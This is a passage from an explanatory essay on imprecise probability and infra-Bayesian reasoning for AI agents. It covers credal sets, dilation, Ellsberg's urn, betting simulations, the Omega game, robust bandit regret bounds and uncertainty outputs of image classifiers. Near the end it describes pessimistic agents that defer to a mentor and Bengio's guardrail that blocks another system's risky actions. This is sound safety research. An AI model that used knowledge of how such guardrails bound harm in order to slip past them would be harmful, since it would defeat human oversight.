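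### Evidence that makes beliefs vaguer

A credal set's range of probabilities for an event can widen whichever result the agent observes, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010. You know nothing about some proposition X. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on heads. They hide which side is heads, and the coin lands with "X" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

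"X" shows if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false. The probability of heads given that "X" shows therefore equals your probability for X. If your probability for X ranges from 0 to 1, your probability for heads widens from exactly one half to that whole range. The same happens if "not X" shows.

White thought this absurd because, in his view, a message you can't interpret shouldn't change your mind about a fair coin. But the message is evidence about the coin unless X is exactly as likely as not. If you were 90% sure of X, for example, seeing "X" should make you 90% sure of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two possible messages leave you with different credal sets, even though the range of probabilities for heads is the same in both.

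Dilation can still do harm, even with this explanation. Suppose that before you look at the coin, someone offers you a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Its expected value is 2.5, so you would accept. After you look, its lowest expected value is −10 whichever message you saw, so under maxmin you would refuse. You would therefore give up as much as 2.5 to avoid looking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone with a single probability. Bradley and Steele have tried to save part of this result for credal sets. Even so, an agent with a reason to avoid evidence is poorly suited to work that depends on checking.

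### Plans that don't survive the news

Updating can also reverse a plan. In the urn example, suppose that someone will announce whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100. If it isn't, the agent may bet $100 on red or on black. Planning to bet on red amounts to choosing bet III, and planning to bet on black amounts to choosing bet IV. A maxmin agent prefers bet IV, so it plans to bet on black.

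Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. Updating each distribution separately gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. Under maxmin, the agent now prefers red, so it abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

The agent could foresee this and pay someone to hold it to the plan. Or it could start from a larger credal set, chosen so that updating never causes a reversal, as the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003. Here that means combining every probability of yellow with every later probability of red. The agent would then have to treat the probability of red as anywhere from 1/9 to 1, even though it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It would also prefer III to IV from the start.

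A third response is to carry out the plan because it was the best plan. The agent's bet after hearing "not yellow" then depends on what it would have won had the ball been yellow. P2 forbids this kind of dependence, but the infra-Bayesian update, from a theory developed for AI alignment, is designed to keep track of such payoffs. For a designed agent, this response seems to have the smallest drawbacks of the three, since the agent can store its plan and doesn't have to distort its beliefs about the urn.

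### Learning from complete ignorance

An agent that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis may never learn, as in the example of the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. But narrowing the starting range isn't always enough. Peden and colleagues note that a range from 0.1 to 0.9 also stays fixed if the evidence doesn't change the probabilities that the distributions at its two ends assign to the hypothesis.

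A more active remedy is to discard distributions that predicted the evidence badly. Under a rule called Alpha Cut, the agent keeps a distribution only if it gave the evidence at least a fraction α of the highest probability that any member gave it. Peden and colleagues test a version with α = 0.75 and find several faults:

- After one head, the range for heads jumps from "0 to 1" to "0.75 to 1", so the agent has already ruled out a fair coin.
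- Another 199 heads in a row leave that range unchanged.
- An agent with a slightly narrower starting range that has seen three heads and a tail gives heads a probability of at least 0.74 and tails at least 0.72. It would pay $0.60 for a $1 ticket on each and be sure to lose $0.20.

The second and third faults arise because this version makes separate cuts for heads and for tails, and sets each lower bound at 0.75 times the upper one. The agent could instead make a single cut by comparing how well each possible bias predicted all the tosses so far. After 200 heads it would then keep only biases above 0.998, and its bounds for heads and tails would be consistent with each other. It would still rule out a fair coin after one toss, which is a serious objection to setting α so high.

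### Precise and imprecise learners on the same task

Several simulations have compared these learners. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that bet on a simulated coin whose bias they didn't know. In each game, a program saw four tosses and could then bet on the fifth or abstain. A ticket paying 1 on heads had a random price between 0 and 1, and a ticket on tails cost 1 minus that price. The programs played 1,000 games in a row and remembered the tosses from earlier games. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each coin bias of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

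The precise program, Stan, started with a flat prior over the bias. After n tosses with k heads, its probability for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The imprecise programs started with a set of priors whose probabilities for heads on the first toss ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads range from (k + 1)/(n + 100) to (k + 99)/(n + 100).

After 24 heads in 25 tosses, Stan's probability for heads is 0.93, while the imprecise range is 0.20 to 0.98. If a heads ticket costs 0.55, Stan buys it. A maxmin program abstains, because either bet would lose on average under some probability in the range. A program that uses the probability in its range closest to 0.5 will bet on tails.

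Stan did best overall. When the coin landed heads 10% of the time, a player who knew this would bet on heads in about 100 of the 1,000 games, those where the ticket cost less than 0.1. Stan bet on heads in 103. The best imprecise program, which gave three quarters of the weight to each bet's highest expected value and one quarter to its lowest, bet on heads in 133. The maxmin program abstained in about 77 games and earned the least. Updating by Dempster's rule narrowed the ranges slightly, to between 0.21 and 0.98 in the example above, but made no detectable difference to earnings.

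Caution didn't prevent losses either. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, reports a related study that tested nine decision rules for imprecise programs. None did better than Stan for any bias. Stan was also the best at avoiding an overall loss, because its early winnings covered its later losses.

Peden and colleagues gave Alpha Cut the same task and found that it did not do significantly better than ordinary imprecise updating. After eight heads in nine tosses, when a heads ticket costs 0.7, Stan bets on heads while both imprecise programs bet on tails. Another imprecise method, which takes its range from a confidence interval, matched Stan, but only with the optimistic decision rule and an unusually low confidence level of 50%. Because the interval depends only on the tosses, this method can start at "0 to 1" and still learn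 quickly. However, an agent that updates this way can suffer a sure loss over a series of bets.

These results show that slow learning hurts performance, but they don't show that imprecise agents have to learn slowly. Each prior in the imprecise programs' set counts for as much as about 100 earlier tosses, while Stan's counts for two. Walley proposed a set in which every prior counts for only two tosses. After k heads in n tosses, its range for the probability of heads is k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). The range starts at 0 to 1 and narrows to between 0.89 and 0.96 after the 24 heads in 25 tosses. With this set, an agent would have bet on heads, as Stan did. However, an agent using it stops learning if there is any chance, however small, that it misreads each toss.

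The task also suits Stan, because the bias never changes and a flat prior is a sensible choice for it. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that some other precise priors would do worse than the imprecise programs. They also say that Stan would lose early bets on the total number of heads in 5,000 tosses, because it would give a probability of nearly 1 to a total close to 2,500. This claim is wrong, since a flat prior makes every total equally likely, as in the earlier example of 100 tosses.

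### Going with a best guess

DiGiovanni doubts that performance could ever settle the question. Averaging results over a set of test problems means deciding how much each problem counts, which requires a view about what problems the agent will face. This is a fair objection to drawing general conclusions from coin tosses, but it is weaker when the agent's task is well known.

DiGiovanni's example is whether a campaign to pause AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose that after much thought you find neither side better supported, but you don't find them equally supported either. If someone forced you to guess, you might say a pause would help, but the guess would feel arbitrary.

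Adding a little evidence shows how this differs from even odds. An open letter in favour of a pause has nearly 34,000 signatures. If you thought the two sides were exactly balanced, another 6,000 signatures should tip you towards a pause. It seems more reasonable to remain undecided. A range of probabilities can represent this, because it can shift from "0.45 to 0.65" to "0.46 to 0.66" in response to the new evidence and still include one half. DiGiovanni would use maximality to rule out any option for which some alternative is better under every distribution, then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences.

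Critics reply that even a forced guess can contain useful information, which an agent may lose by refusing to guess. Skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for political events do much better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that this record doesn't show that every extra decimal place helps, and that it is little evidence about forecasts of the far future, where nobody has a record. By the same reasoning, an agent that has handled thousands of requests to "sort out" a file, and has learned what the users wanted, should have a fairly precise probability for (b).

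The other main complaint is that maximality permits too much. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives affects population, economic growth and much else far into the future, and under some reasonable probability distributions the total expected effect is worse than that of granting wishes. One such distribution is enough for maximality to permit either donation. DiGiovanni replies that the problem comes from trying to evaluate all consequences for all time. For ordinary goals, maximality still rules out obviously bad choices, because no plausible distribution makes walking blindly into the road safer than using the pavement.

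But the file in the shared folder is an ordinary matter too, and maximality still permits both moving it and asking. The harm from indecision then depends on how the agent breaks the tie. In the 2024 simulations, the programs that by far most often ended with an overall loss used a rule even more permissive than maximality and picked at random among the options it allowed. When Radzvilas and colleagues replaced the random pick with the bet that had the best possible expected value, earnings rose markedly. The agent in the folder can break the tie by asking, which maximality permits with or without the third option, and it will learn from the user's answer which of (a), (b) and (c) is true.

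## Does an agent whose models are all wrong need more than one prior?

The coins in those simulations had a fixed bias, and Stan, the precise learner, started with every possible bias among its hypotheses. Its hypotheses therefore included the truth, an assumption that learning theorists call realizability. Much of the case for a single prior depends on this assumption. If a Bayesian gives the true hypothesis any positive probability, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that its forecasts will eventually match what happens, provided it keeps to the same way of acting. There is no such guarantee if the true hypothesis isn't among those it considers.

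Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent in the real world can't count on realizability. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such agents. Its hypotheses describe only part of the world, usually with a credal set, and the agent judges each one by its worst case.

### Why the true world isn't on the list

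A Bayesian agent makes a forecast by computing what each of its hypotheses predicts, so no hypothesis can require more computing than the agent has. An exact model of the world would require far more, because the world contains the agent itself, along with people and other machines. The agent is therefore certain, wrongly, that the world is simple enough for it to compute. In an interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy called this "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

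An agent can't fully model itself either. If it had a perfect forecast of its own next choice, it could read the forecast and do the opposite. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity and points out that it affects agents that rewrite their own code and agents that try to predict each other. If Alice and Bob had perfect models of each other, Bob's model of Alice would contain a perfect model of Bob.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty for two players who each try to learn the other's strategy. Suppose each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may be too sophisticated to belong to H itself. If both players use strategies outside H, each is wrong about the other. Nobody has yet found a general and natural class that includes strategies that learn to do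 well against everything in it.

One commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that any of this prevents learning, because an agent may be able to identify a rule that it can't compute. Suppose a hidden rule gives a number for every network of dots and lines, and the number is either always the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to each other or always the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are impractical to compute for large networks. But the agent can find out which rule it is by asking about a network of 50 dots that are all joined to each other, since the answer is 50 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

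A reply granted the example but called such cases rare. It is very hard to believe that a designer could write down a feasibly learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. This seems right for the universe, but many tasks require much less. In the shared folder, exactly one of (a), (b) and (c) is true, so the agent's list of answers is complete. But the agent lacks an exact model of how this user's notes and messages come about, and it needs some model of that process to learn from them.

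### A coin that never settles

Gelb shows how much a missing hypothesis can matter by applying Stan's rule to coins without a fixed bias. The rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the probability of heads settles at one half. The agent never notices the pattern, but one half is at least the correct long-run share of heads.

Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

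| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear again until the next run is over. It favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of each run, and because the runs keep doubling in length, these stretches double too. Its probability for each side swings between one third and two thirds for ever.

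The agent favours the right side on about two thirds of all tosses, and its average squared error is about 0.22 per toss, slightly better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. But more data never makes it more reliable. Adding the hypothesis "the runs double in length" to its prior would solve the problem for this coin, though the prior would still lack some other pattern.

### The Omega game

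Gelb's main example is a game against Omega, an extremely good predictor. The game has two yes-no questions, and all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. In each round Omega picks one to ask, and the player can answer "yes", answer "no" or decline. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the true answers and can predict what the player would say to either question.

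Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth and that Omega's choice of question tells him nothing. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 per round, so he plays. But the answers he would give are both right only a quarter of the time. In every other case, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His true average is

1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475,

a loss of 47.5 cents per round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book. It isn't one in the strict sense, because Bob wins some rounds, but he is almost certain to lose money if he plays for long.

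Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assumes nothing about how Omega chooses. Her credal set contains every distribution that makes the four combinations of true answers equally likely, whatever rule Omega follows. For any pair of answers she might plan to give, Omega picks out her mistakes under one of these distributions, which makes playing worth −0.475. Declining is worth 0 under all of them, so she should decline under the maxmin rule.

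Ingrid has a reason to decline only if Omega can also predict any coin she might toss to choose her answer. Suppose she hears the question and then tosses a coin. If Omega can't foresee the toss, she will be right half the time whichever question it asks, and she will gain $0.05 on average under every distribution in her set, so a maxmin agent should play. Infra-Bayesians often allow for a predictable coin by treating any source of randomness as part of the environment, since the source might be biased or insecure.

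Bob can't stop losing just by noticing how often he is wrong. After a few dozen rounds, he will see that he is wrong about three times in four. If he still believes that his answer doesn't affect which answer is right, he should conclude that switching every answer would make him right three times in four. He would then expect to gain 3/4 × 1.10 − 1/4 × 1 = $0.575 per round by switching. But Omega foresees the switch, so Bob keeps losing. To stop, he needs a hypothesis such as "whatever I answer, I will probably be wrong", which makes the right answer depend on the one he gives. Gelb concludes that Bob must either accept an odd causal structure or keep losing.

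The game need not involve causation running backwards in time, because Bob's way of making decisions shapes both his answer and Omega's prediction of it. A Bayesian whose prior includes this possibility can learn to decline, just as Ingrid does. But the usual theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, leaves this possibility out, because its environments respond to what an agent does and not to how it decides. Bob also can't turn his rough hypothesis into a detailed model of Omega, since that model would have to contain Bob. The game is therefore strong evidence that an agent needs hypotheses about being predicted, but weaker evidence that it needs more than one prior.

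### Hypotheses that cover only part of the world

Kosoy gave Filan an example of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution under which that is certain, and the odd-numbered bits are unrestricted. The hypothesis would still be true if the odd-numbered bits followed a pattern too complex for any computer.

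Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set of distributions. Kosoy replied that any average is itself a single distribution, with definite probabilities for the odd-numbered bits. If the agent can compute that distribution, it is again falsely assuming that the whole world is simple. A reasoner who assigns probabilities to the even-numbered bits but not to the odd-numbered ones is already using a credal set.

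The agent still has a prior, but over sets instead of single distributions. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of a plan is

V(plan) = the sum over i of wᵢ × (the lowest expected payoff of the plan under any distribution in Cᵢ).

For the coin with doubling runs, one useful hypothesis is that from the fifteenth toss onwards, the share of heads so far stays between 30% and 70%. This is true of the coin, and although it doesn't help the agent predict the next toss, it guarantees that a bet on at least 300 heads in the first 1,000 tosses wins. In the shared-folder example, a similar hypothesis might be that the user always objects to deletions they didn't ask for, with nothing assumed about their other preferences.

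This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. The true world must still lie inside at least one of the sets, and that set must be narrow enough to be useful.

### An update that keeps track of what might have been

Updating each distribution separately can make a maxmin agent abandon its own plan, as happened with Ellsberg's urn. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by adding two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the version for finitely many outcomes. An affine measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b, where neither number is negative. It values a payoff f at

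a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the expected payoff under μ. The agent's state of belief is a set of affine measures, and a plan is worth the lowest value that any of them gives it. In an ordinary credal set, λ is always 1 and b is always 0.

When the agent learns that an event L has happened, each affine measure changes in two ways:

- The distribution loses its weight on outcomes outside L, and the remaining weight is not scaled back up.
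- The offset b rises by λ times the expected payoff from the outcomes outside L.

Finally, the agent adjusts the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

In Ellsberg's urn, 30 of the 90 balls are red. The agent planned to collect $100 if the ball drawn was yellow and to bet on black if it wasn't. The table shows three of the affine measures in the agent's set after it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

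| Yellow balls in the urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | $0 | $33 | $67 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33 | $67 | $67 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 0 | $67 | $100 | $67 |

The lowest value is $33 for red and $67 for black, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. It does not switch to red because the worlds in which black is a poor bet are also the ones in which it was most likely to get $100 for a yellow ball, which offsets the poor bet.

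Kosoy told Filan that plain credal sets are enough for an agent that settles its whole plan in advance and follows it. The extra numbers let an agent reach the same choices by updating as it goes. They make the agent's state depend on its payoffs as well as its evidence, but they don't represent a new kind of ignorance about the urn. With a single affine measure, the update rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

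Infra-Bayesians also use the worst-case rule to deal with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds a small prize, and a predictor puts a larger one in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Kosoy's hypothesis allows the predictor any guess but gives the agent an infinite payoff if the guess is wrong. A wrong guess is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the guess will be right and takes only the closed box. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite payoff with an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event. The method fails if the agent can see into the box before choosing and the prize depends on what the agent would do on seeing the box full. If the box is empty, the agent never faces a full one, so that prediction is never tested.

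Aryal and colleagues ran a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. Their agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no ignorance to represent. An agent that compared whole policies using a single probability distribution would have made the same choice.

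### Traps and intervals

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Safe worlds have no penalties, but in risky worlds the arm that gives the reward more often also occasionally carries a penalty of 1,000.

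The Bayesian agents had a prior for whether the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior for this and assumed the worst, though it used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better. Regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than the best policy for the true world. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently valued most.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
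|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with the right prior | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who thinks 1% are risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with the right prior | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than the one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. A regret of 39.6 then means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

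The Bayesian with the right prior still does better on average when catastrophes are possible. If it has a regret of about 610 in the 1% of worlds that are risky and 0.4 in the others, its average regret is about 6.5, compared with almost 40 for the infra-Bayesian.

The wrong prior also has to give a risky world too little probability. Choosing the better arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it is worth doing only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian that started at 50%, or even 10%, would have avoided the trap once it worked out which arm was better. Every agent's list of possible worlds included the true one, so the experiment tested priors with bad weights, not priors that omit the truth.

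A different test used two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, perhaps set by an adversary. The agents knew only that the first arm's chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues argue that a Bayesian needs to pick some prior and the intervals don't supply one. That is true, but the most obvious choice, a uniform prior over the permitted range, would also have led the agent to choose the second arm, as they acknowledge.

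### What the regret bounds guarantee

Theoretical work has gone further than these experiments. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a kind of problem that later papers call robust bandits. Each arm has a credal set that the agent doesn't know at first. Whenever the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. After T rounds, the regret is

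R = T × V* − the agent's expected total reward,

where V* is the highest average reward that an agent could guarantee by always choosing the same arm, if it knew the credal sets but not the adversary's choices.

Kosoy's example is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will split them between the beach and the cinema, and the split may depend on the lights. The agent learns the average total and prepares for the worst split. An ordinary bandit model would need stable odds for each destination.

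Three results bound the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors:

- Kosoy proved in 2024 that when the credal sets depend on the unknown quantities in a roughly linear way, regret grows no faster than √T. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.
- Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, made the bound grow in proportion to the number of unknown quantities instead of its square. They also proved a √T bound for tasks in which the agent moves between states, where the best earlier bound was T^(2/3). They didn't show how to compute the agent's choices efficiently.
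- Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm in 2026 that achieves √T and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their own earlier bound of T^(2/3) to reach this result.

The efficient algorithm covers only the case where the possible arms form a ball, the possible outcomes form another ball, and the constraints linking them are linear. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of combinations it has found to be feasible, chooses the arm that looks best given that ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the outcomes fall too far outside it.

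Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any algorithm to solve every case quickly. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (the generalized triangle that represents probabilities over a finite list of outcomes), if the arms fill a general shape with flat faces, or if the constraints become slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the credal sets are known. Kosoy and Pathak also describe a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. A standard algorithm called Exp3 can still handle a short list of separate arms.

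These bounds measure regret against a more modest standard than Aryal and colleagues used. In a safe world, the trap-bandit agent fell 39.6 short of the best policy, but it earned almost everything it could have guaranteed without knowing whether the world was safe. An agent with small regret in Kosoy's sense has therefore learned what it can rely on, but it may still be missing easy gains. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

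### One prior, used cautiously

An agent can also be cautious with a single prior. In 2020 the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a Bayesian agent that updates in the usual way but chooses its plans pessimistically. It collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these hypotheses. At any step it can hand over to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. It also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while handing over less and less often.

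In the trap bandit, a Bayesian agent that thinks 1% of worlds are risky would drop the risky hypotheses at a threshold of 95% and walk into the trap. At a threshold of 99.9%, it would keep them and avoid the better arm, despite its bad prior. The hypotheses it keeps depend on the evidence, so it can stop guarding against a danger once the evidence makes that danger improbable enough.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors applied similar reasoning to a guardrail that checks another system's actions. For each proposed action, the guardrail searches for a plausible hypothesis that predicts a high chance of harm, and uses that prediction to bound the chance of harm under the unknown true hypothesis. If the bound is too high, the guardrail blocks the action. In 2025 Bengio and others proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own and could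 serve as such a guardrail, among other uses.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell showed that, without further assumptions, an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate. Their positive results are for agents that can transfer what they learn from one situation to similar ones.

Cohen and Hutter's proofs, like those of Bengio and co-authors, assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list. Their methods protect against a prior that gives the truth too little weight, which is the problem the trap bandit tested. They offer no guarantee if the truth is missing from the list, and partial hypotheses have an advantage in that case.

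### Objections to assuming the worst

The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares rejected the maxmin rule in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014). The term commonly refers to uncertainty that people can't put a probability on. In one of his examples, you face one of two boxes, have no idea which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average gain $3) | gain $2 |
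| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average gain $5) | gain $10 |

The lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so a maxmin agent opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares concludes that maxmin isn't really caution, because it guards against one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest. An agent that fears large losses should give them a suitably low utility, which a Bayesian can do. The argument is sound, but it doesn't count against combining maxmin with such utilities, since a maxmin agent that had them would open drawer B too.

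Soares also complains that maxmin agents must play defensively forever, "no matter how hard nature tries to do them favors", whereas a Bayesian becomes defensive only given evidence of an adversary. The complaint fits the agent in the interval test, which would have kept choosing the second arm however often the first gave a larger reward.

Another critic raised a similar challenge, remarking that people don't choose a plan by how well it would work if they had a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent needn't do so either, because one of its hypotheses can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. In Kosoy's view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't know. Appel and Kosoy give this some mathematical support. If several hypotheses in the class are true, an agent with low regret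 earns nearly as much as the most favourable of them guarantees.

This answer works only if the friendlier hypothesis is on the list. Someone also has to decide which questions get probabilities and which get worst-case assumptions, a division Soares calls arbitrary. One reply suggested that an agent use probabilities where it has enough computing power to calculate them and assume the worst elsewhere. The trap-bandit agent didn't follow any such principle. Its designers chose to treat "safe or risky" as a worst-case question. If they had given the two possibilities weights of 99% and 1%, it would have behaved like the Bayesian with the bad prior.

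Another critic asked why an agent that can't assign probabilities within a credal set should be able to assign them to whole sets. Kosoy replied that the weights can be seen as how much the agent's performance matters under each hypothesis, with less weight on complex ones that take longer to learn. An agent could also use a set of priors over credal sets. Kosoy's papers avoid the question by proving bounds that hold for every hypothesis in the class.

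Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, described the question of when infra-Bayesian agents can learn at all as still wide open. Demski also suggested that the theory might have to be combined with the approach behind logical induction, which relaxes a different part of Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy agreed that the question of learning needed more work, but thought it fairly clear that an agent can learn if its world contains no traps, meaning mistakes it can never recover from. Later regret bounds confirm this for bandits and for tasks that start afresh after each attempt.

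Another critic doubted that results for worlds without traps are very relevant to making agents built on large language models safe. Kosoy didn't dispute this, but replied that safer language-model agents are not a promising route to aligned AI and that researchers first need a theory of agents. But people already use language-model agents, and the work these agents do involves many traps. For example, deleting the only copy of a report can't be undone, so an agent can't safely find out by trial and error whether its user would mind.

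## Do non-additive methods make trained AI models more reliable?

Researchers test most new ways of representing uncertainty on image classifiers, which are neural networks, as are language-model agents. A standard classifier ends with a step called softmax, which turns its scores for the possible labels into positive numbers that add up to 1. A network trained on cats, dogs and trucks therefore divides all its confidence among those three labels, even when the picture shows a teapot. Several research groups have replaced this last step so that a network doesn't have to divide all its confidence among the labels.

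### Weight on groups of labels

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier that outputs a belief function, with an output for each label and further outputs for groups of labels, such as "cat or dog". A hundred labels form about 10³⁰ groups, so the method keeps only groups whose images an existing network represents similarly. It uses 20 groups for the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 3,000 for the 1,000 labels of the much larger ImageNet.

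During training, the target for a group is 1 if it contains the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. With target t and output q, the loss is

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q),

averaged over all groups and images. Two small penalties discourage negative masses and masses that add up to more than 1.

Suppose the trained network gives belief 0.5 to "cat", 0 to "dog", 0.1 to "truck" and 0.9 to "cat or dog". The mass on the pair is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4, so the probability of "cat" may be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. To get a single prediction, the method splits the 0.4 evenly, as Smets proposed, which gives 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck".

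It is unclear how the network would learn how much mass to leave undivided. The loss is proper in the sense used for forecasts, so its expected value is lowest when each output equals the probability that the correct label is in the group. Those probabilities are additive and leave no mass on any pair, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly would be an ordinary probabilistic classifier. The undivided mass reflects how far the real network falls short of that minimum. The shortfall may well be larger on strange images, but the loss doesn't reward the network for leaving mass undivided in the right cases.

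### A credal set from several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. It usually predicts the average of their outputs. The credal wrapper, which needs no new training, instead records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label, and takes every distribution within those limits as the credal set.

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) also changed how the networks in the ensemble are trained. One network learns only from the half of each batch of images on which its loss is highest, another learns from the whole batch, and the rest learn from highest-loss shares between half and all of it. Hard examples may resemble the images the networks will be given in use, so disagreement among the networks reflects more than their different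 random starting points.

This method scores ignorance as the highest entropy of any distribution in the credal set minus the lowest. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 for certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin.

### Possibilities over predictions

A third approach keeps one network but grades how possible each probability distribution over the labels is. In the version that Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, the network outputs a positive number αₖ for each label k. With α₀ for their total, a distribution p has possibility

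the product over all labels of (α₀pₖ/αₖ)^αₖ.

The distribution αₖ/α₀ has possibility 1 and serves as the prediction. The ignorance score is the number of labels divided by α₀. With outputs of 6, 2 and 2, the prediction is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the ignorance score is 0.3, and an even three-way split has possibility 0.23. Outputs of 60, 20 and 20 give the same prediction, but the ignorance score falls to 0.03 and the possibility of an even split falls below one in a million.

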